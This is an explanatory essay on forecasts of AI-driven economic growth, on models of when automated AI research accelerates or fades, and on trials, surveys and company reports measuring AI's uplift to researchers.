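Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, which it expects to happen around 2030 with the arrival of general-purpose robots. Energy and similar inputs would then limit growth. The post attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when those robots will arrive. Its argument for 2030 is that AI's rapid progress on cognitive work will carry over to physical work. This is the least certain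 step, and it assumes that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle to capable robots.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in experts' forecasts. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI would progress.

### One formula, two very different totals

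For the next decade, economists often skip the growth model and add up the savings. A theorem by the economist Charles Hulten says that when the cost of a task falls slightly, TFP rises by the saving times the task's share of total spending. For AI, this becomes

TFP gain = share of tasks AI affects × share of those where it gets used × cost saving × labour's share of income

Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel each used this formula in 2024, and their totals differed by a factor of ten. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs alongside those for three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues.

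| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where AI gets used | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
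| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

(Korinek and colleagues work with logarithms of costs, so the percentages in their columns don't multiply exactly to the totals.)

The tenfold gap between the 2024 papers comes from smaller differences in three inputs that are multiplied together. Aghion and Bunel's share of affected tasks is 3 times Acemoglu's, their share of profitable uses is 2.2 times his, and their cost saving is 1.5 times his.

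AI progress has made Acemoglu's 20% figure for affected tasks out of date. The figure came from 2023 ratings of what language models could help with. Since then, the length of software and research tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months, according to METR's measurements as reported by Tadepalli. A ten-year forecast can't reasonably assume the list of affected tasks will stay at its 2023 length.

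The 23% is out of date for a different reason. Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one task. A general language model spreads its development cost over thousands of tasks, so many more uses should be worth paying for. But firms may be slow to adopt even profitable uses, and Korinek and colleagues still use 20% for actual adoption in their modest scenario. The cost saving is harder to call outdated, because it depends on how workplaces use AI as well as on what AI can do.

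The formula omits σ because weak links barely matter when changes are small. Even when changes are large, weak links matter less than one might expect. In the extreme scenario, the simple formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, while the full model, with σ at 0.5, gives 13.4%. Over a few years, the number of tasks AI takes on and how widely firms use it matter far more than the ceiling does.

The formula also covers only TFP. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, more than twice the TFP gain, because automation creates demand for more capital and investors supply it. GDP rises by 8.3% in the substantial scenario and 1.6% in the modest one. When Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, use and effects, the median answers led to results close to the substantial scenario.

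### What double-digit growth would require

Annual growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15% in 2030. That is the top of the range of 10 to 15% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could bring about. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They argue that five conditions would all have to hold:

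1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, even though other goods still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The condition about spending is another instance of Baumol's cost disease. If households respond to cheap software and legal advice by spending more on nursing and housing, the fastest-growing industries become a smaller part of GDP.

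When automation shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, demand falls short only if the owners neither spend nor invest that income. The worry that it will fall short is older than the current technology. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy of mass production must decline once automation goes far enough, because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. In most models of explosive growth, however, owners invest a great deal of their income, which makes the investment boom possible.

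Jones observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its harms, since a cyberattacker has to break only one essential link, such as the financial system.

The condition about research seems too strong, at least for a short burst of growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, and robotics does not advance. Growth still reaches 15%, because AI takes over almost half of today's cognitive work within a few years. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so the true effect of research could be larger. Sustaining that growth rate after AI had taken over the cognitive work would require either robots or much faster technical progress.

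Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast. The ceiling formula with σ = 1/2 helps show how far this baseline is from Amodei's range. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| Total growth, kept up for 15 years | Tasks AI must do at no cost if all workers move | Tasks AI must do at no cost if workers stay put |
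|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 18% | 32% |
| 10% | 43% | 68% |
| 15% | 59% | 83% |

If cognitive work is a third of the economy, AI without robots could deliver the baseline but not 10% a year for 15 years. If it is half, 10% is just possible, provided nearly everyone who loses an office job finds equally productive work elsewhere. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

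Some predictions go far beyond Amodei's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of growth of 30% a year or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Economists tend to give the lowest forecasts and technologists the highest.

Moll has bet on the lower ones. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August 2026, he and Andrew Ho win unless US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't be enough. Moll staked $40,000 and Ho $200,000, against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such a year is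 20%. The threshold is at the top of Amodei's range, so Moll would still win if the US economy grew by 12% a year until 2033.

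## When does a feedback loop in AI research speed up, and when does it fade?

AI raises the output that pays for research, and it can also do research itself. The improvements it finds go into the next AI system. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but it also uses up an idea that nobody can discover again. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

### Ideas get harder to find

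Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. Industrialised countries had been hiring more researchers for decades without speeding up in this way, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model that fits their record better. A common way to write it is

progress per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles progress, and if λ is 0.5, it raises progress by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever.

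If β is above zero, technology grows at a constant rate only when research effort keeps growing too. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, where λ/β is the *return to research*. If the return is 2, research effort has to grow by 1% a year for technology to grow by 2% a year. Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, and ultimately on population growth.

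For example, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a computer chip at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found rising research effort and falling research productivity in every industry they examined.

The 18-fold fall is small relative to how much chips improved over the same period. If chip density doubled every two years for 45 years, it rose about six-million-fold. With λ at 1, these two figures imply a β of about 0.19, so each 1% increase in density made further progress only about 0.2% harder.

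### The threshold for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's model to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half the training compute to reach the same capability. One simple measure of efficiency is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

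The *total elasticity*, E, is the percentage by which yearly progress changes when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1% and outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay the same. The growth rate is yearly progress divided by A, so it is proportional to A^(E−1).

Suppose algorithmic efficiency quadruples. If E is 0.5, progress per year doubles, but it now adds to a base four times as large, so the growth rate halves. If E is 1.5, progress per year rises eightfold and the growth rate doubles. If E is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same. Starting from the same pace in each case, the next three quadruplings would take:

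| E | First quadrupling | Second | Third | Growth rate after the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | one-eighth of the original |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 8 times the original |

Efficiency can still rise a lot when progress fades. With E at 0.5, it reaches 64 times its original level after 14 years. With E at 1.5, it becomes infinite after two years, and the same eventually happens with any constant E above 1. For progress to keep accelerating without efficiency reaching infinity, E would have to fall back towards 1.

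In Jones's original model, E is just 1 − β. The rough calculation above gives an E of about 0.8 for chips, so chip research by a fixed number of people would have slowed down. For research to speed up, something else has to push E above 1.

### Adding AI to the research team

The research loop adds a second way for existing progress to lead to new progress, through more capable models. Each step in the loop passes on only part of the change it receives, so the loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps.

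In an invented example, E would be 0.5 without AI researchers, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.6%. The AI loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of unit cancels out because capability is the output of one step and the input of the next.

The strengths of parallel loops add, so the AI loop raises E from 0.5 to 0.8. Progress still fades, but more slowly. When efficiency quadruples, the growth rate falls by 24% instead of 50%. If capability affected research twice as strongly, the AI loop would have a strength of 0.6, E would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate. In this example, the AI loop therefore needs a strength of only 0.5, rather than 1, to offset diminishing returns.

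These elasticities can change as AI improves, so a loop that passes the test this year may not pass it next year. They may rise as models take over more of the research, or fall as human judgement, data or compute for experiments runs short.

### Why full automation is not enough

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets those chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers, R rises in proportion to A. Jones's formula then gives

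E = 1 + λ − β

and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which means a return to research above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same test. Below 1, progress fades even though no human is slowing it down. Published estimates for software fall on both sides of 1.

Full automation could still cause an enormous burst of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. Suppose research effort rises a thousandfold overnight, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.75. Progress first becomes about 32 times as fast. It then slows because the return to research is only two-thirds, but it doesn't return to its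 old pace until algorithmic efficiency has risen a million-fold.

That calculation assumes that, even during a thousandfold increase in researchers, each doubling helps as much as doubling a small team would. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this standard assumption is implausible, because more researchers help only if they can divide a problem into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. For example, having a thousand times as many researchers wouldn't cut a three-month training run to two hours. In the formula, λ would fall as the AI workforce grew. The article still forecasts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though probably later than the standard models imply.

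### More AI workers, or better ones?

The formula for full automation also treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes improvements in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in *efficiency*, how much of that work it does with each unit of compute.

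A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more on tasks AI can handle. Its research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/2.

If AI improves only in efficiency and can still do just 90% of the tasks, the human researchers all move to the other 10%. Even with unlimited AI labour, the laboratory can do at most 100 times as much research as its original staff did. Eventually, most of the AI labour sits idle until people finish their part.

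If only capability improves, AI eventually learns to do every task, but the chips still do the work of 9,000 people. Total research effort reaches the equivalent of 10,000 researchers once AI can do 90% of the tasks. It then stops growing, because automating another task only moves the same AI labour around. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows down.

Tadepalli derives separate returns to improvements in AI efficiency and capability. The return to efficiency is the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The return to capability is the number of times the human ceiling doubles for each doubling of that effort, where the ceiling is the most research that human labour would make possible if AI labour were unlimited. Progress accelerates in the long run only if the smaller return is above 1. For example, it would not accelerate if the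 return to capability were 3 but the return to efficiency were 0.9.

Tadepalli divides the two in a slightly unusual way. If an AI writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, because the AI could already do the task. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments. With inputs drawn at random from ranges based on published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, but this does not mean an explosion has a 49% chance. The efficiency return was usually the weaker one.

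In this model, people always do some share of the research tasks. Progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough.

### An acceleration that stays narrow

Even a loop that passes the test might do little for the rest of the economy, because it can run on narrow capabilities alone. An AI system can test thousands of versions of a program overnight and keep the fastest, but it would have to wait ten years to see whether a new way of teaching children to read still helped them by then.

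Cunningham and colleagues derive a separate condition for *broad* capabilities, those that raise economic output. It depends on how much broad capability rises for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, and on whether this response weakens over time. Suppose E is 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that the response of broad capability weakens by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency. The value for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. When efficiency quadruples, its own growth rate rises by 32%, while the growth rate of broad capability falls by 13%.

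Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will surpass people at improving algorithms before it does so at other work. The feedback loop might weaken if that other work needs data that better algorithms can't supply. They expect a narrow acceleration to appear in software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and possibly in computational chemistry. Progress might remain slow in fields where problems are less well defined.

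A system built only to optimise algorithms could still speed up other kinds of work. It might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either would help with work where data are scarce, and the narrow acceleration would quickly become broad.

### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also end because AI improves only some of the steps in training a model. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of what it was, so overall efficiency rises by 82%. Another tenfold improvement adds 9%, and the next adds less than 1%. Overall efficiency can never more than double, however much AI improves that step, because the other step still uses half the original compute.

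In this example, the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improved step equals that step's share of the cost. That share starts at 50%, then drops to 9% after the first tenfold improvement and to 1% after the second, so the loop weakens as the step improves. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini faces the same limit, since even making the routine it sped up instantaneous would have cut training time by only about 5%.

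Some parts of AI research also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. New model architectures are harder to check, since a design that works in a small test may fail in a large model.

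Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples but can reach only to a certain height. The robot quickly strips the lower branches, but the first day's harvest is a poor guide to next month's because the remaining apples are out of reach. A taller robot could start another burst of picking, so a series of better models could produce a series of spurts of progress. While a spurt lasts, it looks much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Telling the two apart requires knowing which parts of the research AI is improving and how much of the total cost those parts still account for.

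### Connecting software, chips and the economy

All these examples hold the supply of compute fixed, so they leave out the investment loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show how loops that would each fade on their own can speed up when combined, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the AI loop had a strength of 0.3 and needed 0.5, so it had 0.6 of the required strength. Suppose a 1% rise in capability also raises revenue by 1%, the developer spends a constant share of revenue on training chips, and 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%, as 1% more algorithmic efficiency does. This investment loop has a strength of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it would also fade by itself. Together, the two loops produce acceleration, because 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above 1.

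Davidson and colleagues build a network of such connections. Better software makes AI researchers better at designing chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Both raise output in the wider economy, which pays for more research in every field. To test the whole network, economists arrange elasticities in a matrix, each measuring how strongly progress in one part speeds up progress in another. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of the loops and takes the place of E. Growth is explosive if this eigenvalue exceeds 1.

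The loops run at different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The network might therefore pass the test long before anyone notices much acceleration outside software.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the same work, estimates that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13% of workers' tasks in every sector, including research. If the same share in every sector were about 8%, the long-run growth rate would double. Growth rises so steeply because, when the network is near the threshold for explosive growth, each round of extra output leads to almost as much extra output in the next. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one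 in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. In one simulation, with software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, output became infinite within six years.

These results depend on a production function in which human tasks can never become a bottleneck. The history of automation is a reason to doubt this assumption. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 13% of people's remaining tasks every eight years since 1950, yet growth has not exploded. Less of that automation may have been in research, where it matters most, but bottlenecks must also have limited much of its effect on growth.

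Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter but show that explosive growth is still possible if machines take over new tasks fast enough. If the pace is only just above that threshold, growth could take many decades to become explosive.

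## How much is AI speeding up the work of AI researchers?

Every formula for acceleration depends on how much more research gets done because of AI. For a single person, researchers call this *uplift*, meaning how many times as much work the person does with AI as without it. Uplift is hard to measure because a person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. The best substitute is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others.

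### Trials that take the AI away

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's early-2025 models.

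Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Earlier studies in real workplaces found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes, all of which can rise without more work getting done. AI may produce forty lines where ten would do, or a programmer may split one change into three. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, then measuring time.

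The result applies to people who know a million lines of code well, and they probably have less to gain from AI than newcomers do. The confidence interval was wide, from 2% slower to 39% slower, and AI has improved a great deal since.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the original trial, which is an uplift of about 1.2, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% saving to a 9% loss for the returning programmers and from a 15% saving to a 9% loss for the new ones.

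METR no longer trusts this design, because many programmers now refuse to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six take nine hours each and the other four take two hours each. If the programmer keeps those four out of a trial, the measured saving is 10%, while the saving across all ten tasks is 38%.

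METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who valued AI most. Some programmers worked on one task while an AI agent did another, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken.

Most of these problems hide gains from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it estimated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the effect of recent models as "material acceleration" but doesn't quantify it. As AI improves, fewer people are willing to work without it, so the strongest kind of evidence is becoming harder to collect when it is most useful.

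### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

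The two answers differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week. The work goes much faster, but the project gains little if the chart was never worth a week of anyone's time. For AI progress, the value gained is a more relevant measure than the increase in speed.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged theirs. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

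Respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, estimated the current one at 2, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. This rise would still be informative if people always exaggerated by the same factor, but respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and it refers to the months in which METR's trial measured a slowdown.

### Inside Anthropic

Most of the evidence about the people who build the leading AI models, as opposed to open-source programmers and academics, comes from the AI companies themselves. These companies have better data than anyone else, but they choose what to publish.

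In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The 80% figure is also a poor measure of time saved, because an engineer still has to decide what the code should do and check that it works.

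Some of the additional code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were evidently useful, but Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's salary, so counting them as four years of work would exaggerate their value.

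In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should remove some of the exaggeration. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely an overestimate.

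Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can, by itself, speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains large models. The model's large lead over a person working on the same code is more informative.

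The other result is about judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with what the researcher did. This grader preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

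Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the person's choice only about 20% of the time. If every moment were one of these two kinds, the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher chose badly in over two-thirds of them. A model could still be useful to a researcher who chose badly much less often than that, as long as the researcher can recognise a better suggestion.

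Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

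### Inside OpenAI

The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, according to *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new family of models. The share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it rose from, for example, 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The growth shows that the company thinks coding agents are a good use of chips that could have run experiments. OpenAI notes that adoption alone doesn't measure research progress.

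OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. This falls far short of adding three researchers for each human one, because many agents run at once and people may discard much of what they produce. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

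Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. This measure is closer to research output than lines of code are, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments anyway.

Cost savings are relatively hard to exaggerate. In *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), OpenAI reports that the largest GPT‑5.6 model rewrote the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic on the chips. Together with related improvements, this cut the cost of serving users by 20%, so the same money now serves 25% more. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts text for the large one to check, and made text generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of this its engineers would have achieved in the same time without AI.

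### AI against human experts

Company figures mix the work of people and AI, so tests in which each works separately are useful. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares how well people and AI design experiments and draw conclusions from the results, which are two parts of what AI researchers call *research taste*. It doesn't test the other part, picking a problem worth solving.

The test has eight unpublished research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or AI model taking it describes an experiment, and a coding agent, the same one for everyone, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. The test-taker then decides what to try next, for up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If that expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach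 a score and a model needed 10, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before then it doubled every 14 months.

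The models' progress is less dramatic when measured by the quality of the end result instead of the compute needed to reach a given score. Measured by quality, it has been steady since 2023, with a doubling every 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress is slow late in a task. If an expert spends the last 20 hours making tiny gains, a model that is only slightly better may reach the same score in half the time.

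None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a really new component, and the better ones mostly combined published methods. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so the lack of novelty reflects what anyone can do in 40 hours of chip time more than a limit specific to AI. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment.

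The tasks also had a quick, accurate score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by at least half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had not done this harder version, so their results might have fallen too.

METR tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. People had already worked on the problem for a long time, and by March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that each further 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour.

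METR then let AI agents continue from that record and calculated their *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people start to achieve more than the agent for the same money. Above that budget, the agent has run out of improvements it can make. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and found horizons between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, $3,000 corresponds to just over 1%, or about one second.

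The agents' own records showed more progress than this. Running times vary a little by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the fastest will end up with some that were just lucky. When METR timed the results again, the apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. Even for the best models, METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes.

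Differences in the models and problems tested may explain why the improvement was only one second when a model can be more than twice as efficient as an expert. The strongest Anthropic model in METR's test, Opus 4.8, had a multiplier of only 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the expert standard. TasteVal also starts from fresh problems, where easy improvements are still available, while speedrun contestants had been making the easy ones for over a year. Much of the work at a leading AI company is probably more like the speedrun. METR's test didn't include people working with agents, who might do better than either alone.

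### From faster tasks to faster research

As with the single routine that AlphaEvolve sped up in Gemini's training, even a perfectly measured gain on one task overstates the gain in the whole. If a task takes up a share p of the total time and AI makes it s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 20 working days, and AI makes writing code eight times as fast.

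| Days spent on | Without AI | With AI | With AI, if review takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing and interpreting experiments | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewing code | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 15 |
| Overall speed-up | | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

An eightfold gain in coding makes the project about one and a half times as fast. If there is more code to check, as Anthropic has found, part of the gain is lost.

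The researcher can work on another project during the six days of waiting, though. Without AI, the project takes 14 days of the researcher's own time. With AI and no extra review it takes seven, so the researcher could run twice as many projects side by side if there were enough chips for twice as many experiments. If the laboratory's chips are already busy, the second project has to wait for them, and the laboratory's progress speeds up by much less than the researcher's uplift of 2.

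The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. An eightfold gain in coding alone would produce a fourfold gain overall only if coding had taken up 86% of their time before AI. That is a lot for people whose job includes deciding what to test and working out what the results mean, so either AI also speeds up much of their other work or the fourfold estimate is too high.

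Better choices of experiment would shorten the wait for experiments to run, which faster coding can't do. If AI reduced the compute needed for experiments by the factor of 2.3 that Opus 5.5 achieved on TasteVal, the six days of waiting would shrink to 2.6. The project would then take 9.6 days, about half as long as without AI. The improvement would be smaller if the researchers already chose experiments better than TasteVal's experts did, or if the project had no clear score to guide the model.

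## Are AI models improving faster, and is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

If AI makes researchers much more productive, the models they build should be improving faster. The three most common measures of model quality capture different things. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores about 150. METR's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. *Pretraining loss* is how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training.

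### An acceleration before AI could help much

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and the time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October.

A bend in a noisy trend can be due to chance, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight curves predict data they weren't fitted to. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in finite time. Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then repeated this with later dates. A curve that bends only to fit noise in past data does badly on this test because it predicts the following months poorly.

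They applied it to four measures. On three of them, the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and have improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test doesn't show whether progress has settled at a new pace or will keep accelerating.

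The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect an acceleration reliably.

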